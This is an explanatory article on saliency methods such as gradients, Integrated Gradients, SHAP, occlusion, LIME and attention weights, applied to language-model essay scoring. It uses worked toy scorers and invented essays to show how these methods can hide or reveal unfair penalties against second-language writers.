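# Saliency methods for explaining language model scores, and whether they reveal unfair differences between groups

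## Language models that score responses, and what makes a score unfair

Automated scoring uses software to grade open-ended answers, such as essays, short explanations in a science test or summaries of a reading passage. The software is increasingly a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. These models contain millions or billions of learned numbers, so nobody can tell just by looking at them why an essay got a 3 and not a 4. Saliency methods are meant to explain a score by assigning each word of the response a share of it. Researchers and test makers hope to use those shares to check whether a model relies on features tied to a writer's first language, race, gender or disability.

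### How the models produce a score

Early scoring systems were easier to inspect. E-rater, which the Educational Testing Service (ETS) built in the late 1990s for the GMAT business-school exam, measured essay properties that its designers had chosen and combined them using a formula with known weights. Current scoring models take the text itself as input and are either trained on human scores or given written instructions.

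A fine-tuned scoring model starts from an encoder, a network such as BERT that has already learned the regularities of a language from a large body of text. The encoder splits a response into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and revises each list several times in the light of the other tokens. At the end one list, h, stands for the whole response. A regression head, which is only a weighted sum, turns that list into a number:

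score = w · h + b

Developers then train the encoder and the head together on responses that human raters have scored, adjusting the weights to minimize the squared difference between model scores and human scores. This calculation usually doesn't directly include the rubric, the written description of what earns each score. The model therefore learns about the rubric through the raters' scores, along with any bad habits those scores reflect.

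The alternative is to prompt a general model with the question, the rubric, the response and perhaps a few graded examples, and have it write out a score. The model needs no training on human scores for that question, but it keeps any associations between style and quality that it learned earlier. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) reports that models trained on human scores agreed more closely with human raters than prompted models did, with no clear difference between simple prompts and prompts that add examples and step-by-step reasoning. General models have improved a lot since then, so the size of that advantage today is uncertain.

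Both language tests and school systems use automated scoring on a large scale. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues, 2026) describes software that works alongside human raters in the TOEFL and GRE exams and without them in the Pearson Test of English. Texas's reading and language arts tests produced 9.69 million written responses in spring 2024. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024), the scoring engine alone determined 72.2 percent of the scores. Human raters scored a random sample of about 10 percent, plus responses that looked unusual or that the engine scored with low confidence, and their scores replaced the engine's.

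### How test makers judge a scoring model

The usual yardstick is agreement with human raters, and the usual measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). Let O(i, j) be the share of responses that got score i from the human and j from the model, and let E(i, j) be the share one would expect if the two sets of scores were unrelated. Then

QWK = 1 − [Σ (i − j)² O(i, j)] / [Σ (i − j)² E(i, j)]

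A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The formula squares each disagreement, so a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss. If the average squared disagreement is 0.3, and unrelated scores would have produced 1.0, QWK is 0.7.

The conventional pass mark for a scoring model is a correlation of 0.7 with human scores. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) traces this threshold to a 2012 framework by Williamson, Xi and Breyer. The rationale is that a model with this correlation accounts for about half of the variance in human scores (0.7² ≈ 0.5). The same framework allows model-human agreement to be at most 0.10 lower than the agreement between two humans.

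QWK measures agreement response by response. A second statistic, the standardized mean difference (SMD), shows whether the model is too harsh or too generous on average:

SMD = (mean model score − mean human score) / standard deviation of the human scores

The customary limit here is 0.15 standard deviations in either direction. On a test where human scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, that allows an average error of up to 0.12 points.

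Neither QWK nor SMD is conclusive on its own. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) points out that QWK depends on the score scale and on how the scores spread over it. Human scores also contain error, so even a model that predicted the ideal score of every response would have a QWK below 1. In *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, Uto (2026) shows how to estimate the highest QWK a model could reach on a given dataset, and that agreement between two human raters can understate it. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test item with an excellent QWK of 0.86 and an excellent SMD of 0.01, on which the model reduced error by only a quarter compared with guessing the average score every time. They measured error against each response's "true score", the average rating it would get from many raters.

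The larger problem for fairness is that a figure for all test takers can hide opposite errors in different groups. If second-language writers make up a tenth of the test takers, and the model scores them 0.18 standard deviations below the human raters but scores everyone else 0.02 above, the overall SMD is zero. Madnani, Loukina and colleagues (2017), in *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring*, therefore built software that computes QWK and SMD separately for each subgroup, a set of test takers who share a characteristic such as first language, gender or disability.

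### What the test is for

Whether a difference between subgroups is unfair depends on the construct, the skill or knowledge that the test's makers want to measure. Madnani and colleagues define a fair test as one on which differences in scores come only from differences in the construct. A construct-irrelevant feature is any property of a response that affects the score but isn't part of the construct. In one of their examples, people whose first language uses the Roman alphabet have a fair advantage on a test of English comprehension, because reading that alphabet is part of what the test measures. Length is their example of a less clear case. Better writers tend to write more, and fluency is part of writing skill, but a model that relies mostly on length will reward padding.

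The professional rules have moved in the same direction. Three American associations jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the industry's main reference. According to Anne Davidson's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* (Center for Assessment, 2025), the 1999 edition treated fairness as largely outside the test developer's job. The 2014 edition made it as important as validity and reliability. It requires that a test measure the same construct and a given score mean the same thing for everyone, and that irrelevant personal characteristics neither help nor hinder test takers. Davidson's example of a breach is a maths test with so much text that it becomes a reading test, which hurts English learners and students with learning disabilities. A new edition was being prepared when she wrote.

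A scoring model normally receives no information about who wrote a response. It can still react to group membership through a proxy feature, a property of the text that is more common in one group, such as a dialect form or a spelling carried over from another language. Madnani and colleagues suggest checking for this by trying to predict the writer's subgroup from the same features the scoring model uses. If the prediction succeeds, the model could be using group membership implicitly, but the information may also be available to the model without affecting its scores.

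### Two essays with the same argument

An invented pair of essays makes this concrete. The question is why cities should plant trees. Essay A reads:

Cities should plant more trees because trees cool the streets. Their leaves shade the pavement, and water evaporating from them cools the air. Old trees do this better than young ones, so cities should also protect the trees they already have.

Essay B reads:

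> Cities should plant more trees because trees lower the temperatur of the streets. Their leafs shade the pavement, and the water that evaporate from them cools the air. Old trees does this better than young ones, so the city should also protect the trees it already have.

Each essay has 47 words, and they differ in five: "temperatur", "leafs", "evaporate", "does" and "have". The claims, the reasons and their order are identical. The errors are typical of someone writing in a second language. "Temperatur" is the German and Scandinavian spelling, so it works as a proxy feature for the writer's language background, though an imperfect one, since a native speaker with dyslexia might also write it.

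Suppose a scoring model gives A a 3 and B a 2. B's lower score is legitimate on a test of English as a foreign language, where grammar and spelling belong to the construct, at least if the rubric gives them that much weight. The same lost point is unfair on a science test that asks how trees cool a street, because B's author has shown the same knowledge of shade and evaporation as A's. Only the rubric differs between the two cases, so examining the model's internals could not reveal whether the lower score is fair.

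Some rubrics contain both cases. The Texas essays get one score for Ideas and another for Conventions, which covers the mechanics of writing. B may fairly lose a point for Conventions, but it should get the same Ideas score as A. A model that lowered B's Ideas score because of "leafs" would be showing what ETS lists among common human rater errors as the halo effect, in which an impression of one characteristic of an essay spreads to the whole.

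### Score gaps and bias

A gap in average scores between groups is not evidence of bias on its own. Suppose native speakers average 3.4 on an exam and second-language writers average 2.9. Madnani and colleagues note that we should expect some differences in performance between groups because schooling and resources are unequal. A test that accurately measures an unequally distributed skill will produce unequal averages. Large gaps call for an investigation, which may show that the scores are accurate.

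A better comparison holds the human score fixed. Suppose human raters gave every essay in two groups a 3, and the model averages 3.0 on one group and 2.7 on the other. The matched score gap is 0.3 points, and differences in skill as the raters judged it can't explain it. The same comparison can be made for a single feature of the text. Madnani and colleagues illustrated this with invented first-language labels, because the public essay collection they used had none. They plotted a grammar measure against the human score for several languages, and the measure was lower at every score level for the group labelled Hindi. Because the labels were invented, the result is not evidence about Hindi speakers. They write that even with real data, such a pattern would only be a reason to look further.

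Holding the human score fixed assumes that the human score is right. For any response,

model score − true skill = (model score − human score) + (human score − true skill)

where true skill means the score the response deserves on the construct. A test maker can measure the first difference on the right-hand side. The second is usually out of reach, because there is seldom a better measure of skill than the raters themselves.

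In the science test example, both essays deserve a 3. Suppose the raters, put off by the errors, gave essays like B a 2, and a model trained on their scores does the same. The model agrees perfectly with the humans, so the matched score gap is zero and it passes the standard check, even though B's author still gets a point too few. Another model ignores spelling and correctly gives B a 3. Measured against the human scores, it appears to favour second-language writers by a full point, so the check flags it.

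Adding raters does not fix this, because averaging their ratings cancels out individual errors, such as those caused by tiredness, but preserves any prejudice the raters share. ETS's list of rater errors also includes stereotyping, in which a fixed impression of a group affects how a rater judges its members.

### Three questions in one phrase

People who want to know whether a model is fair often ask what it "attends to" in the writing of different groups. This phrase is confusing because "attention" is also the technical name for the internal weights that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, uses to mix information between tokens. Those weights are not saliency. The phrase also combines three questions that need different evidence.

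1. Do the scores differ between groups? Answering this takes scores and group labels, and human scores too if the comparison is to be a matched one.
2. Do the responses differ? One group may misspell more words or write longer sentences. Anyone can count this without a scoring model.
3. Does the model treat the same feature differently? The word "leafs" might cost 0.1 points in an essay that otherwise looks like a native speaker's and 0.3 points in one with other signs of a second language. An encoder can do this without a group label, since it revises the representation of each word in the light of the words around it.

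A gap in scores between two groups doesn't show whether a model treats their responses the same way. Suppose a model deducts 0.2 points for every misspelling in both groups, and one group averages one misspelling per essay while the other averages four. The model applies the same rule to everyone, but the penalties create a gap of 0.6 points. On a science test this is still unfair, because spelling is not part of what the test measures and the penalty falls mostly on one group. Now suppose the model deducts 0.2 points per misspelling from a group that averages four and 0.4 points from a group that averages two. Both groups lose 0.8 points on average, so these penalties create no gap, even though the model deducts twice as much for the same error in one group.

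### Why test makers and regulators want explanations

Comparing scores cannot show which words or features a model relied on. In *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025) list the people who need this information: test takers, who need grounds to trust or challenge a score; developers, who need to find and repair faults; and schools and officials, who must defend decisions based on scores. They doubt that a prompted model's written reasons can meet these needs, because such text often doesn't reflect the computation behind the score. They also object that saliency maps highlight parts of a response without laying out the reasoning as steps a human could check or take over.

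The European Union's AI Act treats systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* guidance includes AI grading of exams that count towards a final evaluation in this category. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for such systems to 2 December 2027. In *XAI as Compliance and Design Strategy for Automated Grading Systems*, Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck (2026) point out that the Act gives affected people a right to an explanation but leaves its required form unclear. They warn that a heatmap over an essay may show statistical correlations where a reader expects a teacher's reasons.

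## How saliency methods assign a score to the words of a response

A saliency method returns one number for each token of a response, positive if the token raised the score and negative if it lowered it. This is simple for a model that only adds up points. If every misspelling lowers the score by 0.2 points, each misspelled word gets −0.2. In a language model, the effect of a word depends on the words around it, so there are several reasonable ways to divide up the score, and they give different answers. Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed 105 works on these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and concluded that all of the methods rest on assumptions, which users rarely see. The two assumptions that matter most for scoring are what the method compares the response with and what it puts in place of a word it treats as absent.

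### Two scorers to work out by hand

Two invented scorers show how the methods differ. Each looks at only two features of a response, a and b, which are 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. In the first scorer, a is a correct reason and b is an example:

F = 2a + ab

A response earns 2 points for the reason and 1 more for the example, but the example earns nothing without the reason.

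The second scorer marks a one-point science question about how trees cool a street. Here a is a mention of shade and b a mention of evaporation:

F = min(1, a + b)

Either one earns the point, and mentioning both earns nothing extra.

In both cases, the response being explained contains both features, written (1, 1). A method compares this response with a baseline, a reference input that here contains neither feature, written (0, 0). Both scorers give the baseline a score of 0, which leaves 3 points to divide between the features in the first case and 1 point in the second.

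### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the score changes when one input changes very slightly. For F = 2a + ab, the gradient is 2 + b for the reason (a) and a for the example (b). At (1, 1), these gradients are 3 and 1. The usual next step is to multiply each gradient by the value of its input. Both inputs are 1 here, so the saliency values are also 3 and 1. They sum to 4, but the score is 3. For F = min(1, a + b), both gradients are 0 because a + b is 2, which is above the cap of 1, so a slight change in either input doesn't change the score.

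A gradient describes only how the score changes in the immediate neighbourhood of the response, and the score may be flat there even if it rose between the baseline and the response. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) used a one-variable example of this to argue that plain gradients fail a basic requirement they called sensitivity. It requires that if a response and its baseline differ in a single feature and get different scores, that feature gets a nonzero attribution.

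Because a word can't be changed slightly, gradient methods consider slight changes to its embedding, the list of numbers that stands for a token when it enters the model. The gradient for a token, g, is a list of the same length. Multiplying g by the embedding e entry by entry and adding up the products gives one signed value, g · e. Some studies instead use the length of g, which measures how sensitive the score is to a token but not the direction of the effect. Gradients take little compute because one backward pass through the network yields them for every token.

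### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy was to move from the baseline to the response in a straight line and average the gradients along the way. They called the method Integrated Gradients. For an input x and a baseline x′, the share of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the response. For text, the points in between are blends of embeddings that don't correspond to any actual words. A token's share is the sum of the shares of the entries in its embedding.

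On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both features of the toy scorers equal α. For F = 2a + ab, the gradient for the reason is 2 + α, which averages 2.5, and the gradient for the example is α, which averages 0.5. For F = min(1, a + b), both gradients are 1 until the halfway point, where a + b reaches the cap, and 0 after it, so each feature gets 0.5.

In both cases the shares add up to exactly the score minus the baseline's score. This property is called completeness, and Integrated Gradients has it whenever the model is smooth enough for calculus to apply. Completeness alone doesn't make an explanation right, since shares of 1.5 and 1.5 would also add up to 3.

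Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at evenly spaced points. For F = 2a + ab, five points give 2.6 and 0.6, which add up to 3.2 instead of 3, an error of almost 7 percent. Twenty points give 2.525 and 0.525, an error of less than 2 percent. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the correct total, although they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise developers to check the sum and add points if it is too far from the correct total.

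Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, applied the method to three essay scorers, one of them built on BERT, and kept the error in the sum of the words' shares below 5 percent. Their baseline was an empty essay, represented by zeros. They chose it because an empty essay should get a 0, in which case the words' shares add up to the essay's score. But a model may give an empty essay a score other than 0. If it gives the empty essay 1.2 and the full essay 3, the shares add up to only 1.8.

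### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. Applied to a response, it adds the features one at a time, records how much each raises the score when it arrives, and averages over every possible order of arrival. For n features,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ F(S with i) − F(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and F(S) is the score when only those features are present.

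Two features can be added in only two orders. Under F = 2a + ab, if the reason is added first, it raises the score by 2 and the example then raises it by 1. If the example is added first, it leaves the score unchanged and the reason then raises it by 3. The averages are 2.5 for the reason and 0.5 for the example. Under F = min(1, a + b), whichever feature is added first raises the score by 1 and the other leaves it unchanged, so each averages 0.5.

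Integrated Gradients and the Shapley method give the same shares for both scorers, but they don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example F = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley method splits the output equally, because neither feature can raise the minimum above 0 alone. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

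Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, unified several existing methods under the name SHAP. They showed that Shapley values are the only additive shares with three properties: the shares add up to the output, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of the other features.

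Scoring every subset of words takes a lot of computation. Essay B, the second-language essay about city trees, has 47 words, which form about 141 trillion subsets. In practice, SHAP programs score a sample of them and estimate the rest.

### Deleting words: occlusion and LIME

Occlusion deletes one word, scores the response again and takes the difference:

saliency of word i = F(response) − F(response without word i)

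*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) set out this approach for text and applied it to single words, phrases and the internal units of a network. *AISA* (2026), a system that classifies written narratives about safety in highway construction, uses the same formula. The formula needs no access to the model's internals and takes only 48 runs for essay B.

If F = 2a + ab, where a marks the reason and b the example, deleting the reason lowers the score from 3 to 0 and deleting the example lowers it from 3 to 2. Occlusion therefore assigns them values of 3 and 1, which add up to 4 rather than 3 because the point that requires both features is counted twice. If F = min(1, a + b), the score stays at 1 when either feature is deleted alone, so both values are 0.

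Deleting a word can also damage the grammar, which matters particularly for essays. The first sentence of essay B is ungrammatical without "because", so if the score drops, the cause may be the loss of the word itself or the damaged grammar. Replacing the word with a neutral placeholder reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since placeholders are rare in the real essays used to train a model.

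In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed deleting many words at once. Their method, LIME, creates thousands of variants of a text by deleting random sets of words, and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the model's output from the words that remain, giving more weight to variants close to the original. The formula's coefficients are the saliency values. Their experiments used 15,000 variants per text and limited the formula to ten words. In its standard form for text, LIME treats each distinct word as one feature, so the four occurrences of "trees" in essay B would get a single value. They warn that if the model is far from linear even near the original text, there may be no linear formula that describes it faithfully.

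LIME's results depend on how strongly its weighting favours variants close to the response. For F = 2a + ab, weighting all four combinations of a and b equally gives 2.5 for a and 0.5 for b. Using only the response and the two variants with one deletion gives 3 and 1, the same as occlusion. For F = min(1, a + b), the same change lowers both values from 0.5 to 0. Lundberg and Lee found the weighting that makes the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values, and their widely used program Kernel SHAP is LIME with that weighting.

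### How redundant cues can hide

| Method | F = 2a + ab, score 3 | F = min(1, a + b), score 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Occlusion | 3 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 2.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The zeros in the last column are a serious problem for anyone looking for bias. Suppose a model takes one point off any response with typical second-language errors, no matter how many it contains. Essay B has five. When occlusion deletes one, the score doesn't change, because the other four still trigger the penalty. All five words get 0, so the map shows no sign of the penalty even though the model took a full point off for the writer's language background.

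Integrated Gradients and Shapley values assign −0.2 to each of the five words. That is better, but a reader who looks only for large values could still miss that they add up to a full point. Deleting all five words together would reveal this, but an auditor would first have to suspect that those words belong together.

A zero from occlusion is still correct in a narrow sense, because removing that word alone would not change the score. The Shapley value measures how much the word adds on average as the response is built up from nothing. Sarpong and Commey argue that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which properties one wants an explanation to have.

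### How the choice of baseline changes the result

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which every embedding is zero. No real text has such embeddings, but they argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, so a zero embedding represents no information. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) uses the embedding of the padding token, which fills unused space in an input. *The Explanation Game* (2019) lists two other options for the baseline, the model's output for an empty string and its average output over many inputs.

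The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of a result even when the model and the essay stay the same. For example, a linear scorer might deduct 0.2 points per misspelling from an essay that has two. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear scorer whose features vary independently, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. The essay's spelling contributes −0.4 against a baseline with perfect spelling, −0.2 against the average of a group that makes one misspelling per essay, and +0.4 against the average of a group that makes four.

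Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, use this effect on purpose, though on tables of personal data rather than text. They compute Integrated Gradients for the same person against several baselines, each the average of one group's members who share that person's true outcome. The resulting values show what distinguishes the person from a typical member of each group. Values computed with a zero baseline measure something different, so the two kinds of value aren't comparable.

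Shapley methods also need a rule for filling in missing features. One rule uses values from reference inputs, regardless of the remaining features. The other predicts the missing features from the remaining ones. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two rules agree only if the features are independent of each other, which features of writing rarely are. For example, a model might give one point for correct grammar and ignore spelling, in a set of essays where half have both right and half have both wrong. For an essay with both right, the replacement rule gives spelling a share of 0. The prediction rule gives it 0.25, because good spelling predicts good grammar and therefore a point. The prediction rule can thus make a proxy feature that the model never uses look like part of the reason for a score.

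### From tokens to words, sentences and features

Encoders often split rare or misspelled words into several tokens. If "temperatur" becomes three tokens with values of −0.10, −0.04 and −0.06, the word's total is −0.20 and its average is −0.07. Only the total preserves completeness. The average understates the effect of a misspelled word compared with a correctly spelled one that the encoder keeps whole. Splitting may also change the values themselves. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), words that a model split in two got lower values than words it kept whole, although the comparison covers only a few prompts.

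To explain grades for answers in a data mining exam, *ExASAG* (Törnqvist, Mahamud and colleagues, 2023) added up token values to get the value of each word, then averaged the word values in each sentence. The average left out stopwords such as "the" and "of" so that sentences with many of them wouldn't look neutral. Leaving out stopwords is sensible for finding the sentence that mattered most for a grade, but it would be a poor choice for studying second-language writing, where many errors involve these words.

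Encoders like BERT also add special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text. Singla and colleagues found that most of the saliency in their BERT scorer fell on these tokens. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, computed values for all tokens and then left out the special ones. This makes the maps easier to read, but the remaining values no longer add up to the score.

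Researchers can also add up the values across a whole response, for example over all its misspelled words. The total depends on whether they keep the signs. Values of +0.3 and −0.3 add up to 0, but their absolute values add up to 0.6. The signed total measures the net effect on the score, while the absolute total measures the combined size of the effects, including those that cancel out. The next section covers further problems with averaging these totals over the writers in a group.

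An analyst can also score a named feature directly, rather than computing 47 values and adding some of them up. For example, the analyst can treat all the misspellings as one player in the Shapley calculation, or delete them all at once. Under F = min(1, a + b), deleting a and b together lowers the score from 1 to 0, which reveals the effect that single deletions missed.

### Why attention weights are not saliency

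A transformer uses attention weights to mix information between tokens. They are appealing as an explanation because they are easy to colour in on a page: for each token, they are never negative and add up to 1. But because they have no sign, a high weight on "leafs" could accompany a higher score, a lower one or no change.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention picks out the important words. They used recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in sequence, with one layer of attention on top, for text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For film reviews, the rank correlation of attention was about 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with occlusion, where 1 would mean the same order of importance and 0 no relation. For sorting posts into hockey and baseball, both correlations were close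 to 0.1. Jain and Wallace also shuffled the attention weights at random. For one negative review, this typically changed the predicted probability by only 0.006, so very different attention maps would "explain" nearly the same output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the argument from shuffling. The network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so swapping in different weights breaks the model one wants to explain. They also objected that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. On some of the tasks, attention hardly mattered. The F1 score on news topics (where 1 is perfect) was 0.960 with equal weights on every word and 0.964 with learned attention, so shuffling the weights there proves little.

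In their most persuasive experiment, they transferred the attention weights from the trained model to a simpler network that processes each word separately. In detecting diabetes from hospital discharge notes, the simpler network reached an F1 of 0.75 with these weights, 0.40 with equal weights and 0.50 with weights designed to mislead. The learned weights clearly contain information about which words are useful.

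These findings are compatible because attention can carry information about useful words without measuring how much each word changed a particular output. An audit of scores needs that measurement. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) similarly concludes that people who use attention as an explanation usually want to know which input tokens mattered most, and that saliency methods suit that purpose better.

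The case for attention is weaker still in current models, which have many layers, each with many separate sets of attention weights, called heads. A 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 used in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) has 28 layers of 24 heads, so each pair of tokens has 672 attention weights. To show one weight per word, a method must choose among these weights or average them. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), methods that combine attention with gradients generally do better than attention alone.

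### What to attribute in a prompted model

A fine-tuned scoring model outputs a number, and saliency methods divide that number. A prompted model writes text. Before it writes the score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including "2", "3" and "4". The most natural quantity to attribute is the expected score:

expected score = Σ r × P(r)

where r runs over the points of the scale. Suppose a model gives essay B a 2 with probability 0.45, a 3 with 0.50 and a 4 with 0.05. The expected score is 0.90 + 1.50 + 0.20 = 2.6. Without one of the misspelled words the probabilities become 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, and the expected score rises to 2.8. Occlusion gives the word −0.2. An analyst who looked only at the most likely score would see a 3 both times and give the word 0.

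*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses this expected value to trace ratings back to components inside the model. ("LLM-as-a-judge" is the usual name for a language model that rates text.) *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that picking the most likely score discards the rest of the distribution, so two quite different assessments can end up as the same number. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the expected score consistently outperformed the most likely one, and Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, found that scoring from the full distribution usually did. Both results come from judging text in general, not exams.

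Another possible target is the log-probability of the score that the model gave. *Grad2Reward* (2026) multiplies the gradient of this quantity for a judge's decision by each token's embedding, to reward the useful parts of an answer during training. The disadvantage for a study of bias is that the sign no longer shows whether a word helped or hurt the writer. If the model gave a 3, a word can lower the log-probability of that score by making either a 2 or a 4 more likely.

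The prompt also contains the question, the rubric and perhaps some graded examples, and saliency methods can attribute part of the score to these tokens. The baseline should remove the response and keep everything else, so that the explanation covers only the student's words. Singla and colleagues did the equivalent for one of their scorers, which compares each essay with stored examples, by keeping those examples in the baseline.

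Researchers have also developed methods for large generative models. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) uses AttnLRP to find out which parts of a long prompt matter. AttnLRP passes the output backwards through the network and divides it at each layer among that layer's inputs. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, introduced gradient methods that beat established ones in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, in tests that deleted tokens in word prediction and translation tasks. Running time still limits some methods. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports 1,230 seconds per 1,000 inputs of 2,048 tokens for a method that also uses second derivatives, and 690 seconds when it splits the inputs into overlapping windows. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are still common choices for classifiers built on models like BERT. For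 example, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) used both on hate speech detection in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*.

### When the model writes its reasoning first

Many prompted models write out reasoning before they give a score. The response then affects the score both directly and through that reasoning. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes this structure for models that answer questions about images and proposes following the contributions through the intermediate text.

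Suppose the model writes that essay B "contains several language errors and deserves a 2" before it gives the score. If this text is kept, deleting "leafs" from the essay will hardly change the score, because the reasoning already determines it. A gradient at the score token has the same weakness. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that judges' score distributions often become sharper after reasoning, so the expected score moves close to the most likely one and single words have little visible effect on it.

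Alternatively, the model can write new reasoning after every deletion. This captures both routes, but the reasoning, and therefore the score, varies from run to run. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two averages of 100 runs has a standard error of 0.07, which is small enough to detect an effect of 0.2 points. Testing all 47 words of essay B this way takes 4,800 runs, with 100 for each deletion and 100 for the full essay.

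Some methods analyse the reasoning itself. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) analysed whole sentences and found that a few, typically ones that plan or backtrack, have an outsized influence on what follows. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides the text into units, removes them one at a time and estimates how the probability of each unit depends on the earlier ones. In a grader's reasoning, such a method could show that a remark about language errors determined a content score. Finding the words in the essay that prompted the remark would take a second analysis.

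### When only an interface is available

Gradients and attention weights require access to the inside of a model. Companies that offer their models only through an interface usually don't give users this access, which leaves occlusion, LIME and sampled Shapley values. *MaxShapley* (2025) shows that the Shapley approach can work without this access, though its purpose is to divide credit for an AI-written answer among the sources behind it. It compares its own faster method with standard Shapley values, which are calculated by having a language model score how well each subset of the sources answers the question.

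How much an analyst can learn depends on what the interface returns. Some interfaces return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, which the analyst can use to calculate the expected score. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) mentions a commercial interface that returns only the top 20. That is enough for a scale from 0 to 4, but one essay question in Singla and colleagues' data is scored from 0 to 60, so the list would omit some possible scores. If the interface returns only text, the analyst has to run the model many times and average the scores, so each deletion takes as much computation as it does with written reasoning.

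### Faithfulness and plausibility

A saliency map is faithful if it reflects what the model's output depends on, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing the two and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

Researchers usually measure plausibility by asking people to mark the words that justify a decision and comparing those marks with the saliency map. Törnqvist and colleagues asked two graduates in data mining and computer science to mark the passages that justified a pass or a fail. SHAP and Integrated Gradients agreed with these marks to a similar, limited degree. This comparison tests whether the maps resemble an expert's reasons, but not whether the model relied on the same passages.

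Tests of faithfulness delete words and watch the output. The benchmark *ERASER* (2019) defined two of them, which carry over to scores:

comprehensiveness = F(response) − F(response without the top words)

sufficiency = F(response) − F(top words alone)

Suppose a model gives a response a 3, and the map ranks "shade", "water" and "cools" as the three words that raised the score most. Without these words the score is 1.8, so comprehensiveness is 1.2. With only these words it is 2.6, so sufficiency is 0.4. A faithful map should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Deleting any three words might lower the score, so the 1.2 drop should be compared with the drop from deleting three random words. If that drop averages 0.3, the map's top words affect the score more than random words do. To avoid depending on one cut-off, *ERASER* also averages the results after deleting the top 1, 5,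 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens.

*ERASER* was designed for classifiers, where deleting important words should make the predicted class less likely. In a scored essay, the important words may be errors that lowered the score, and deleting them should raise it. A test that deletes these errors together with words that raised the score can give a result near zero even for a perfectly faithful saliency map, so it should handle the two kinds of words separately.

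Redundancy is also a problem for these measures. Suppose F = min(1, a + b) and an explanation includes only the mention of shade. Its sufficiency is 0, which is ideal, because the response earns the point with shade alone. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, which suggests a poor explanation, because the response still earns the point for evaporation when shade is removed.

*ERASER*'s classification results show how far plausibility and faithfulness can diverge. One task was to decide from articles about medical trials whether a treatment had an effect. Attention weights matched the passages that doctors had marked far better than gradients or LIME did, scoring 0.51 against less than 0.02 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Yet deleting the words with the highest attention changed the predictions no more than deleting random words did. On film reviews, attention again matched the human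 marks best, but LIME had the highest comprehensiveness, at 0.19, compared with 0.13 for attention and 0.06 for random words.

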